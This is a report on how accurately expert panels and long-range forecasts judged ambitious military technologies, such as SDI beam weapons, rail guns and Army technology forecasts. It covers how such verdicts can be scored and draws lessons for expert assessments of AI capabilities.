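# How well expert reviews judged ambitious weapons technologies, and what carries over to AI

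## What is an expert technical review of a weapon, and how can its verdict be scored?

A technical review of a weapon is a study in which a group of experts judges whether a technology can do what its promoters claim. Governments have ordered such studies at least since the Second World War, usually when a proposed weapon is expensive and relies on science that ministers and generals cannot check for themselves. Scientific societies have started a few themselves. Reviewers have studied long-range rockets, the atomic bomb, lasers to destroy missiles in flight, and computers to help command battles. Many of their verdicts are now old enough to compare with what happened later. The comparison is also relevant to AI, because governments and AI companies now ask experts a similar question about whether a given AI model, or its successor in a year's time, can help someone make a biological weapon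 or break into a power grid.

### Who does the reviewing

Much of the record comes from the United States, where the same few bodies appear repeatedly. They differ in who funds them, who chooses their members and how much secret material the members see.

JASON is a group of 30 to 40 scientists, most of them academics, who have advised the US government since 1960. Government agencies pay it to study their questions. The members meet for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California, and answer with equations and arguments from first principles. All of them hold top-secret clearances, and half to three-quarters of their studies were secret, according to Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future* (2011). JASON picks its own members. About 2002, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency that then supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, told the group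 to admit three people, and withdrew its funding when JASON refused. Another Pentagon office took over the funding and then cancelled the contract in 2019, when the group cost about $7 million a year and produced 12 to 15 reports, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Congress told the Pentagon to keep using the group, and it still operates.

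The Defense Science Board was closer to its customer, the Pentagon. Under the board's *DSB Charter*, filed in May 2022, the Pentagon paid its running costs of about $3.7 million a year, set its tasks and approved up to 40 members for terms of one to four years. Members received only travel expenses. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that it was merging the board into a new Science and Technology Innovation Board (War Department, 2026).

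The National Academies are private institutions that elect their own members. For a long time, the National Research Council carried out their studies of this kind. Congress and the armed services commission the studies. In the 1990s, for example, the US Army, Navy and Air Force each wanted a long-range technology forecast, and two of the three hired the Council, according to *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense* (Lyons, Chait and Valdes, 2009). The Academies appoint a committee, which follows a written statement of task, and outside experts review the draft. Finkbeiner notes that the Academies prefer unclassified work and can take years to complete it.

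Congress once had its own reviewer, the Office of Technology Assessment. According to the American Physical Society (APS), the professional body of US physicists, the office was founded in 1974 and had about 150 staff and $22 million a year when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Committee chairs, the office's director and its governing board, which included six senators and six House members, could each request a study. Under the U.S. Code (2000), the office could publish its findings except where publication would break security statutes.

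The APS has also reviewed weapons itself, in two different ways. For its 1987 study of laser and particle-beam weapons, it sought grants from two private foundations and assembled its own panel. The government let the panel see secret material but required a security check on the text. According to Lubkin (1987), *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the panel submitted what it considered an unclassified report in September 1986, but the Pentagon's missile-defence office declared about half of it secret. The report was released seven months after it was submitted. For a later report on missile defence, Lamb, Grego and Wells, in *Missile Defenses and National Security*, asked the society for $25,000. They proposed themselves as chairs, recruited the other members, and planned to rely on published work rather than do original research. Their sources would include the unclassified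 summaries of a 2011 Defense Science Board study and a 2012 National Research Council study. This avoided the security check but meant judging a secret programme without access to secret material.

Independence of the JASON kind sounds as if it ought to produce better verdicts. Whether it did is something the record has to show.

### Four claims inside one verdict

"Will it work?" runs together four claims, and reviewers can be right about one and wrong about the next.

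1. *Physical possibility.* The laws of nature allow the effect.
2. *Engineering.* Someone can build the device at the size, weight, power and reliability that the job demands.
3. *Timing.* They can do so by a stated date.
4. *Usefulness against an opponent.* The device still does its job after the other side has reacted to it.

Finkbeiner reports a case in which JASON accepted one claim about a weapon and rejected another. The army wanted a rail gun, which uses electric current to shoot a projectile along a pair of metal rails. JASON agreed that such a gun could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but judged that shrinking it to fit on a tank would take "too many miracles". The Pentagon ended the programme.

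The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, the 1987 beam-weapon study, used almost the full split. Its terms of reference separated the physical basis of the beams from the feasibility of full-scale components. On timing, the panel estimated that an informed decision would require a decade or more of intensive research. It also considered the attacker's options, which might be cheaper and easier to develop than the defence. It listed the topics it left out, including cost and arms control.

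The fourth claim differs from the others because it depends on what an opponent does as well as on physics. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2022) points out that civilian research usually faces a fixed problem, while a missile defence faces people who will look for ways to disable it or get round it. The opponent may adapt after the review is finished, so a correct verdict on usefulness can become wrong even if the weapon stays the same. Anything an opponent does to defeat a weapon, such as adding decoys or building missiles that burn their fuel faster, is called a countermeasure.

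Each claim also depends on the ones before it, so a weapon that physics forbids fails on all four. Suppose a panel gives a 90% chance that physics allows a weapon. If it does, the panel gives a 70% chance that engineers can build it at all; if they can, a 50% chance that they do so on time; and if they do, a 40% chance that it beats the opponent. The chance of a useful weapon on schedule is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 13%. So a panel can consistently think the science is sound and advise against the programme.

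An invented example shows how the marks can differ. In 1990 a company offers to build a one-megawatt laser by 2000. The laser would be mounted on a ship and burn through the casing of an incoming missile. The most powerful laser demonstrated so far produces 10 kilowatts. The performance gap, the ratio of the performance a task requires to the best performance so far, is therefore 100, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A panel reports in 1990, and someone checks its verdict in 2015.

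| Claim | The panel's verdict in 1990 | What had happened by 2015 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | Nothing in physics forbids it | A one-megawatt laser ran in 2003 | Right |
| Engineering | Engineers can fit one on a ship | The navy had one at sea in 2004 | Right |
| Timing | Not before 2010 | It worked at sea in 2004 | Wrong dismissal |
| Usefulness against an opponent | It will stop the missiles an enemy fires | The enemy added a heat-resistant coating in 2008, and the beam no longer burned through in time | Wrong endorsement |

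A journalist would have called this panel too timid in 2004 and too trusting in 2015, with some justification each time. The company missed its own date by four years.

A wrong endorsement is a verdict that a technology would work, or would work by a certain date, when it did not. A wrong dismissal is a verdict that a technology would not work, or would not work soon, when it did. A missed technology is an important development that a forecast does not mention, so there is no verdict to score. The Internet is a major example. Lyons and colleagues observe that STAR 21, the Army's 1992 forecast, did not anticipate its impact.

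### Readiness levels

Engineers have a standard scale for the second claim, called technology readiness levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s and the Pentagon later adopted. At level 1 someone has observed the basic principle, at level 2 someone has worked out a possible use, and at level 3 experiments support the concept. Components work together in a laboratory at level 4 and in realistic surroundings at level 5. A prototype works in realistic surroundings at level 6 and in its intended setting at level 7. At level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in actual use.

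The scale is useful but easy to misuse. A level applies to a device only at a stated performance, so the 10-kilowatt laser in the example might be at level 4 as a 10-kilowatt laser but no higher than level 3 as a one-megawatt naval weapon. Promoters will tend to quote the higher level. The steps also take different amounts of time and money, so knowing that a project is at level 5 does not tell anyone when it will reach level 7. The scale also does not account for changes in what the opponent uses, so a weapon can reach level 9 against last year's missiles and still be useless against this year's.

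### What makes scoring hard

A negative verdict can end a programme before it produces the evidence that would test the verdict. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms-control official at the State Department, spent $20,000 on a JASON review of a proposed "hafnium bomb", whose backers promised the power of a small atomic bomb in something the size of a hand grenade. By Zimmerman's account, which POGO quotes, the reviewers found fatal flaws and Congress killed the programme soon afterwards. JASON may well have been right, but the cancellation is not evidence of that. Its members suspect that they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that do not work. Finkbeiner adds that the group does not formally track what became of its studies, so the estimate rests largely on the assumption that its verdicts were right.

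This skews the record. An endorsed programme tends to continue until it visibly succeeds or fails, but a dismissed programme stops, so a mistaken dismissal may never come to light unless another country or service pursues the idea.

A weapon's goals can also change after a review. A 1999 US law restricted the national missile defence to limited attacks, which people took to mean a few unsophisticated missiles from a country such as North Korea, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited". It would be unfair to score a panel that had judged the defence against the first goal as if it had also judged it against the second.

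Secrecy can also hide the verdict, the outcome or both. Congress ordered a JASON study of whether missile defences could tell warheads from decoys, and the Missile Defense Agency took seven years to release an unclassified summary. In August 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), accused the National Nuclear Security Administration of trying to withhold even the unclassified summary of another JASON study requested by Congress, on the plutonium cores of US nuclear weapons. The Union is an advocacy group critical of the plan to make new cores, and it took the study as support. JASON's summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), finds that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that present weapons performance is not in question, but it also urges the agency to establish the capacity to make new cores in case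 ageing causes trouble later. If the summary had been withheld, outsiders could not have checked the Union's reading of the study.

Some verdicts cannot be scored because no outcome could show them to be wrong. One of JASON's government sponsors described to Finkbeiner a hypothetical agency whose own advisory board does not like to reject the director's favourite technology, and so recommends further research. JASON's own plutonium summary is also hard to score. It predicts that the research plan should reduce uncertainty and deliver updated assessments by the 2030 fiscal year, "if appropriately supported, focused, prioritized, and scheduled". If the assessments are late, the delay could be blamed on poor support or management of the plan, so the missed date alone would not show that the prediction was wrong.

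Finally, the famous cases are not a random sample. An eminent scientist who declares a weapon impossible a few years before it flies makes a better story than a panel that correctly turns down a bad idea. Suppose a panel rejects 100 proposals, of which 5 later work, and historians record all 5 mistakes but only 5 of the 95 correct rejections. Readers of those histories would see an error rate of one in two, when the true rate was one in twenty. Cancelled programmes have the opposite effect, because they hide wrong dismissals. There is no reason to expect the two biases to balance.

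### The scoring rule

To try to handle these difficulties, the rest of this report marks each of the four claims separately and gives no mark for a claim the reviewers did not make. Each mark is right, wrong endorsement, wrong dismissal or open. The report judges claims about the goal as the reviewers received it, at the performance and date they named, against the outcome as of December 2026 unless the text gives another date.

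A claim stays open if its date has not arrived, if the programme stopped before a real test, if the evidence is secret, or if the wording would fit any result. The 2022 APS missile-defence report is open for the first reason. Its study group judged that the capabilities of US systems against North Korean long-range missiles were low and would probably stay low for 15 years, until about 2037, or 2040 counting from the revised edition of 2025. Reviewers of a cancelled programme can still be scored if somebody else tested the same claim, for instance by repeating the underlying experiment.

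Reviewers sometimes conclude that nobody yet knows enough to decide, as the APS panel did in 1987. That conclusion counts as neither an endorsement nor a dismissal of the engineering, but if the reviewers estimate how long it will take to know enough, that estimate is scored for timing. Missed technologies count only against forecasts that set out to survey a whole field, since a panel asked about one laser isn't responsible for predicting other technologies.

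Marks of this kind can show which errors reviewers make and in what circumstances. They can't be added up to give an error rate, because the cases are not a random sample. Measuring an error rate requires checking every prediction in a whole forecast, including the dull ones.

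## How accurate have forecasts of military technology been when someone counted?

A few researchers have gone through old forecasts item by item and counted how many were correct. Their scores for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from their different rules for calling a forecast correct, though they also picked different forecasts. They all scored broad surveys of future technology rather than verdicts on single weapons, so their results are at best a rough guide to how often a panel reviewing one weapon would be right.

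### Eighty-one predictions about 2020

The 76% comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Philip Perconti, then its director. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and kept five that were specific enough to score: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army project called Army After Next, and *The War in 2020*, an adventure novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters.

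From these they drew 81 statements, mostly about ground warfare. Two examples are that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout and that swarms of armed drones would destroy numerous ground targets. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, and anything too vague to score or too secret to judge from open sources.

Ten senior Army scientists, all civilian employees with doctorates and 20 to 30 years' experience, then judged the statements. They marked only those in fields they felt they knew, which produced 637 marks, between four and ten for each statement. A statement earned a full mark if, by 2020 and in any technologically developed country, the system had reached readiness level 8 (finished and tested). It also earned a full mark if the system was on sale or in use, even experimentally. Judges could give part marks. Where the judges disagreed,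 Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing mark rather than the average, leaning towards the judges who knew the field best and towards clear published evidence.

The mean score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also offer two looser measures. By the first, 66 of the 81 statements (81%) earned at least half a mark. By the second, 72 (89%) pointed to areas where researchers had made significant advances and still had funding. A forecast can get credit under the second measure even if the weapon does not exist, as long as work on it is advancing and funded.

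The average covers a wide spread:

| Category | Statements | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired at targets in direct view | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of view | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |

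Kott and Perconti grouped the first four categories as "physical" technologies, which averaged 0.65 over 43 statements, and the other three as "informational" technologies, which averaged 0.87 over 38. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they counted every statement with at least half a mark as a hit, which gave 30 hits out of 43 for the physical group and 36 out of 38 for the informational group. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap at least that large would occur about 0.4% of the time (P = 0.0044, chi-squared test). Counting only statements with more than half a mark reduced the hits to 27 and 32, and raised the probability to 3.5%.

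Those probabilities are probably too small, because the test treats the 81 statements as independent and they are not. At least 14 of them mention drones, so a forecaster who was right about drones in general could get credit several times. The line between the groups is also unclear. Four of the eight statements under cyber and electronic warfare concern weapons that attack electronics or communications with powerful bursts of radio energy, and many people would call those weapons physical. But even if all four had received the highest score, moving them to the other group would only narrow the gap, leaving means of roughly 0.68 and 0.85.

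The score of 0.50 for weapons fired at targets in direct view matters most for judging ambitious weapons, since that category includes lasers and electromagnetic guns. It rests on only nine statements, and some of them contradict each other. Peters and the magazine article predicted an aircraft laser that could destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon predicted that no ground or air platform would have a laser weapon. Peters predicted an electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship, while O'Hanlon expected none on land or in the air. The two statements in each pair could not both be right, but that doesn't explain the low score. If each pair earned one mark in total, the remaining five statements also averaged 0.50.

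### What the 0.76 leaves out

Nobody knows how hard these predictions were. One statement drawn from O'Hanlon's 2000 book was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Another was that satellites and radar aircraft such as JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. The usual remedy is to compare forecasts with a baseline. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of educated people taken at the time of the forecast, or a simple extension of the existing trend. Kott and Perconti had neither. The forecasters added little if an ordinary newspaper reader in 1996 would have scored 0.70 on the same statements, but a great deal if that reader would have scored 0.30.

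Kott and Perconti also deleted the caveats. Where a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed this to say that it would be available by then. The forecaster therefore gained or lost a full mark on a cautious guess, depending on whether it came true, so the scores can't show whether forecasters knew which of their predictions were less certain. Kott and Perconti say they had to ignore O'Hanlon's long discussion of the uncertainties.

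The judges worked for the Army, and so did Kott and Perconti, who settled the judges' disagreements and concluded that such forecasts are useful for managing research money. Outside judges would have been better, but the sample marks in the paper show no obvious generosity. The US Marines had flown the tilt-rotor V-22 in Iraq from 2007, yet most judges gave only half a mark to the prediction that a "combat air platform" would use tilting rotors, presumably because the V-22 carries troops rather than fights.

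The choice of sources makes the figure hard to apply to expert panels. Twelve of the statements draw on a novel, and novelists choose technologies to suit the plot. O'Hanlon contributed to 33, far more than anyone else, so the mean depends heavily on one careful analyst.

Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that the forecasts missed, a gap they regard as perhaps far more serious. A forecaster who lists only safe predictions can score 100% while overlooking everything important. Kott and Perconti deliberately stopped at readiness level 8, because use in battle depends on whether a war breaks out. Their score therefore measures engineering and, loosely, timing, but not usefulness against an opponent.

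Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeated the figure for the NATO Defense College as "76% or better", depending on how an accurate forecast is defined, and recommended that NATO use long-term forecasting to guide its research decisions. Connable (2026), however, in *Betting on blue*, another paper for the college, judged that the methods and data behind forecasts of land warfare are inadequate. In the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a committee found no substantive evidence that the US Army connects its research with its work on future warfare. Kott told that committee that surprise usually comes from when and how someone uses a technology, rather than from the technology itself. If so, scoring forecasts by whether the predicted systems exist will leave out much of what surprises armies.

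### A panel report, marked after sixteen years

*An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army’s STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008) is the closest thing to a scored panel report. It reviews STAR21, the National Research Council's 1992 forecast for the Army. For the review, which the Army's chief scientist requested, senior scientists in the Army's laboratories and research office graded the sections on their own fields. STAR21's technology chapters looked about 15 years ahead, so that period had ended by the time of the review. Its chapters on long-term research looked about 30 years ahead, so the scientists graded those about halfway through the forecast period.

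Lyons and colleagues sorted 104 topics into five lists. They judged that the panel was about right on 28, underestimated progress on 6, overestimated it on 27, was wrong on 23, and missed 22. (The lists add up to 106 because neural networks and RISC, a type of computer chip, each appear twice.) Of the 84 entries outside the "missed" list, 28 were about right, or one in three. However, the graders chose which topics to discuss, and nobody checked every prediction in the 675-page full study. Most graders read only the summary volume, and some of the "missed" items appeared elsewhere in the study.

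The overall grade was about C, though the section grades average closer to C+. Ten of the 19 sections earned a B, seven a C and two a D. These grades don't measure accuracy alone, because the graders also judged the quality of the work. Both Ds went to the sections on manufacturing, partly because the graders thought those sections were too short.

The STAR21 panel made its worst errors on weapons by endorsing the wrong technologies. It expected free electron lasers to shoot down missiles from the ground or from space, which the graders marked wrong. These lasers make their beam by sending very fast electrons through a row of magnets, and the American Physical Society's panel had studied beam weapons of this kind five years before STAR21. The Army stopped work on free electron lasers in the early 1990s, soon after STAR21 came out, and the one that a US national laboratory was developing for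 the Navy in 2008 had an average power of 2 kilowatts. The STAR21 panel did better on solid-state lasers, where the graders thought it had been about right and in one respect too cautious.

The panel also overestimated the electromagnetic gun. In 2008 the graders thought it was still about 20 years away, mainly because of the compulsator, the spinning machine that stores energy and releases it in a pulse. The Army was building a two-megajoule compulsator, but it was too big for a combat vehicle. JASON had seen much the same obstacle to putting such a gun on a tank. The graders themselves predicted that an artillery version might be demonstrated by 2018–2020 and, if that succeeded, enter service by 2025, but the Army still has no such gun.

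The missed topics may have mattered more. They include the World Wide Web, wireless communication, the spread of handheld satellite navigation, small drones, and robots for dealing with roadside bombs. The panel worked from 1988 to 1992, just before the Web took off. The Air Force's own forecast from 1995 predicted the growth of the Internet and wireless networks, but by then people were already using web browsers.

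Lyons and colleagues suggested in their 2009 follow-up that committee members with strong biases or conflicts of interest can skew a forecast towards their own fields. In the 2008 interviews, the Army's scientists said they already knew the trends in their fields and did not need such a study to inform them. They valued it because it helped them justify their plans and budgets to the Army's leaders, which a forecast can do well without being accurate.

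### How 14% and 76% can both be right

The lowest score comes from a study that consultants carried out for the Pentagon, covering about 300 technology forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, forecasts for up to ten years ahead were right 38–39% of the time, and those for 11 years or more were right 14% of the time.

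Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, in either direction. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. If someone in 1990 had predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and an army had fielded one in 2008, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast a full mark. Fye and colleagues would call it a failure, because it was off by 12 years and their rule allows nine for a 30-year forecast.

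*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a larger study by the same consultants, applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from technology to population. After excluding 12 extreme cases, it had 423 left. The predicted event had happened at some point for 236 of these forecasts (56%), but within the rule's window for only 152 (36%). About 20% of the forecasts were therefore right about the event but wrong about its timing.

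Mullins's study also gives a reason to doubt that 14% is typical of long-range forecasts. The technology forecasts in it were right 37% of the time, and accuracy did not fall beyond ten years. The original 14% is probably due in part to the particular forecasts in that sample. It is also weak evidence about the 20-to-30-year range that interested Kott and Perconti, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

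An older scoring falls between the extremes. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each prediction on a five-point scale. They judged about 45% accurate. One of the four worst-rated predictions was an inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. On the most natural reading of that statement, they were about twice as confident as they should have been.

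| Scoring | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from 1991–2000 about 2020 | The system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% (mean mark) |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 for 2000 | Judges' average rating was "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of 10 years or more | The event came within 30% of the predicted interval | 35% |
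| Lyons and colleagues | 84 entries from STAR21 (1992) | Army specialists called it "about right" | 33% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts of 11 years or more | The event came within 30% of the predicted interval | 14% |

The scoring rules also affect the STAR21 figure. If the panel received full marks where it underestimated progress, since the technology did arrive, and half marks where it overestimated progress, its score would rise from 33% to about 57%. This adjustment is crude, but it shows how much lenient scoring could change the result.

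### Are experts any better than a guess?

The same consultants reached conflicting results on whether experts are best at predicting if something will happen. In the 2013 study, Fye and colleagues concluded that they are, because expert forecasts produced the highest number of events that eventually happened, though quantitative methods were better at predicting the date. In Mullins's data, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts left after the trimming had come true, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts that extended a numerical trend. When the experts' events did happen, they came about six years earlier than predicted, on average.

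Mullins's experts scored 16% under the 30% rule, the worst result for any method with a reasonable number of forecasts. But this is weak evidence about expert panels in general, because nearly all of the forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its early work for the Air Force. RAND had developed the Delphi method of questioning experts, which the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between rounds.

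For experts, the figures do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method is more accurate than an uninformed guess. Mullins put the success rate of a random guess at 21%, and the experts managed 17% in the trimmed sample. The statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as a guess and did not disprove this for the experts, so they may have been worse. Muehlhauser, whose organisation paid for the study, did not find the 21% convincing.

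An earlier count, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was not related to it at all. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is discouraging for reviewers who have to judge how a weapon will fare against an opponent.

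### Why forecasts about information technology score higher

Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others in three separate samples. Albright found that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field, including defence, exceeded 50%. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about information technology scored 0.87 for accuracy, compared with 0.65 for the others.

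Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers were already getting steadily more capable and their cost was falling, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Mullins's figures fit this, since forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, more often than those made by any other method with a large sample. The electromagnetic gun had no such trend to extend. Its designers had to solve particular problems, such as the size of the power supply, and a forecaster had little basis for predicting when they would. Forecasts of information technology may also have scored higher because civilian companies build and sell most of it, and Kott and Perconti gave full marks to anything on sale.

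Graders gave STAR21's section on computing and robotics a C, below the B for advanced materials, and judged that the panel's most significant omissions were in computers and communications. Kott, Perconti and Albright marked only what forecasters had written down, so such omissions could not lower the scores. People who forecast information technology may usually be right about what they list and still overlook the developments that matter most. One panel is not enough to establish that, but it is a reason for caution in applying the 80% or the 0.87 to forecasts of AI progress.

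The STAR21 grades also show how much a forecast's score depends on when it is graded. In 2008 the graders listed neural networks as both "overestimated" and "wrong", noting that they "have not taken hold, at least not in the Army". That was fair as a judgment of timing, since the forecast's 15 years had passed, but within another decade neural networks had become the basis of modern AI.

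## Were physicists right about the beam weapons of the Strategic Defense Initiative?

The American Physical Society's 1987 panel was right in its main conclusion that the lasers and particle beams of the day were far too weak to stop a Soviet missile attack, and that nobody knew enough to say whether research could make them strong enough. Almost 40 years later, no country has a beam weapon that could stop such an attack. The panel was less successful at judging which beam weapons were most promising. The lasers it described as more attractive never became working weapons, while a type it judged at least 100,000 times too weak shot down a ballistic missile in 2010.

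### The first answers to Reagan

In a television speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars. Much of the early interest was in hitting missiles during the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, while the engines burn. The hot exhaust is easy to see, and the missile still carries all its warheads and decoys. But the defence has only minutes to hit the missile over enemy territory, from satellites that may be thousands of kilometres away. Beams that travel at or near the speed of light seemed to suit the job, although the programme also studied rocket interceptors in space.

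The Pentagon asked more than 50 scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, to identify promising approaches and plan the research. Many of them worked for weapons laboratories or defence contractors. Their unclassified summary, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Department of Defense, 1984), described the technical challenges as "great but not insurmountable".

The panel's case relied partly on using several layers of defence. If three layers each let through 10% of the warheads, only 0.1% get through all three. In the largest attack the panel considered, with over 30,000 warheads, that would be about 30. This multiplication assumes the layers fail independently. The panel asserted that any given Soviet response would affect only one phase of the missiles' flight, but a decoy that fools the sensors of one layer could also fool those of the next.

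Fletcher's panel was more cautious about time and thought the critical problems, including boost-phase defence and the survival of the satellites, would probably need ten to twenty years of research. It also said that nobody could make an informed decision before the end of the 1980s on whether to develop a system. The Pentagon's covering letter was bolder and expressed confidence that American ingenuity would make the president's vision a reality.

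In the same month, the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense, was much less hopeful in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984), written for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote" that it should not guide public expectations or national policy. Cities are concentrated and fragile, so it would be disastrous if even a small fraction of warheads got through, and the Soviet Union had ways to defeat every proposed defence. For example, it could build missiles that burned out faster. The SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, burned for about five minutes, but Pentagon studies had found that a missile about the size of the American MX could burn out in under one minute if its designers gave up 25% of its payload. It would then finish its boost at 80 to 90 km, where the air still blocks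 some beams.

Carter had full access to secret material but concluded that it made little difference, because the important physics was well known and the weapon designs were still too vague for secret details to matter. He also warned that the "front runners" among the technologies were likely to change. A panel from the Union of Concerned Scientists was blunter and called Reagan's shield "unattainable", according to Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars*.

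### How the physicists measured the gap

The APS set up its own study because physicists disagreed so widely about Reagan's proposal. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate in laser physics, and Kumar Patel, who invented the carbon dioxide laser, chaired it. Several members came from military or weapons laboratories, and two of them, Petras Avizonis and Robert Clem, had served on Fletcher's panel. *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* records that the Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, had encouraged the study, hoping it would unite scientific opinion behind the president's aims.

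*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, compares each device's best demonstrated performance with what missile defence would require. The panel started with the energy needed to destroy a missile, then accounted for losses in the air and at the mirrors to find what the device must produce. It divided that figure by the best result so far to get the performance gap.

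One example is the excimer laser, which uses an electron beam or electrical discharge to make short-lived molecules in a gas that emit pulses of ultraviolet light. The panel estimated that about 25 megajoules (MJ) had to reach the missile. It assumed that only a quarter of the energy would survive the trip from the ground, so the laser had to emit 100 MJ. The most energetic single pulse until then had carried about 10 kilojoules, roughly 10,000 times less than required.

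| Device | Best demonstrated by 1987 | Required for missile defence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | Over 200 kW (later corrected to over 1 MW) | About 20 MW | At least 100 (later corrected to 20) |
| Iodine chemical laser | 5 kW | About 500 MW, from the stated gap | At least 100,000 |
| Excimer laser | 10 kJ in a pulse | 100 MJ in a pulse or short train of pulses | 10,000 |
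| Free electron laser, near 1 micrometre | About 1 MW at its peak | 1 GW on average, with peaks of 100 to 1,000 GW | 100,000 to 1,000,000 in peak power |
| Neutral particle beam | Enough current or enough voltage, but not both | Over 100 milliamperes at a few hundred million volts | 100 in voltage and 100 in duty cycle, at the required current |
| Electron beam | Guided over 95 metres | Over 1,000 km to destroy a missile | At least 1,000 in average power and about 10,000 in distance |
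| X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion | Laser effect demonstrated | No figure | No figure |

Chemical lasers get their energy from reactions between gases. Neutral particle beams are streams of fast hydrogen atoms. The duty cycle is the fraction of time the accelerator runs.

A single ratio of achieved to required performance can leave out other problems. A particle beam weapon needed enough energy and enough current at the same time, but some accelerators had reached the right particle energy with a hundredth of the necessary current, and others had enough current at too low an energy. The free electron laser's 1 MW was a momentary peak, so comparing it directly with the required 1 GW average would make the laser look far closer to the requirement than it was.

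The rest of the system had gaps too. To correct for turbulence, a ground-based laser needed a mirror with more than 10,000 small actuators that could reshape it about a thousand times a second. Experimenters had used fewer than 100, at low power. Clouds would also block the beam. The panel calculated that five widely separated sites would give a 99.7% chance that at least one was clear, and seven would give 99.97%. Those figures are consistent with each site being cloudy about 31% of the time, independently of the others. An electrically driven weapon in orbit would need about 1 GW during a battle, and generating that power chemically would use more than five tons of fuel a minute on each platform.

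Bloembergen and colleagues wrote that even in the best circumstances "a decade or more of intensive research would be required" for an informed decision about whether beam weapons could be effective and survive attack. They did not conclude that the weapons were impossible.

### Were the numbers wrong?

The APS report's fiercest critics worked for the programme or advised it. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, another member of Fletcher's panel, wrote a 70-page response, and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore helped present the criticisms to Republican members of Congress. Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who chaired the programme's science advisory committee, told them that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration" (Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report*, 1987). *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial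 Study on SDI* (Holmes, 1987) called on the APS to withdraw the study.

The critics were right about chemical lasers. The report's summary gave a demonstrated power of 200 kW, but its third chapter gave more than 1 MW. According to Physics Today (1987), the panel had the correct figure in an early draft, but the programme office changed it during the secrecy review. The office relented after a trade magazine printed the true figure, and the panel then corrected the chapter but forgot the summary. The required power was therefore 20 times the demonstrated power, not 100 times, although the panel maintained that the record-setting design could not be scaled up much further and that a more powerful laser would need a different one.

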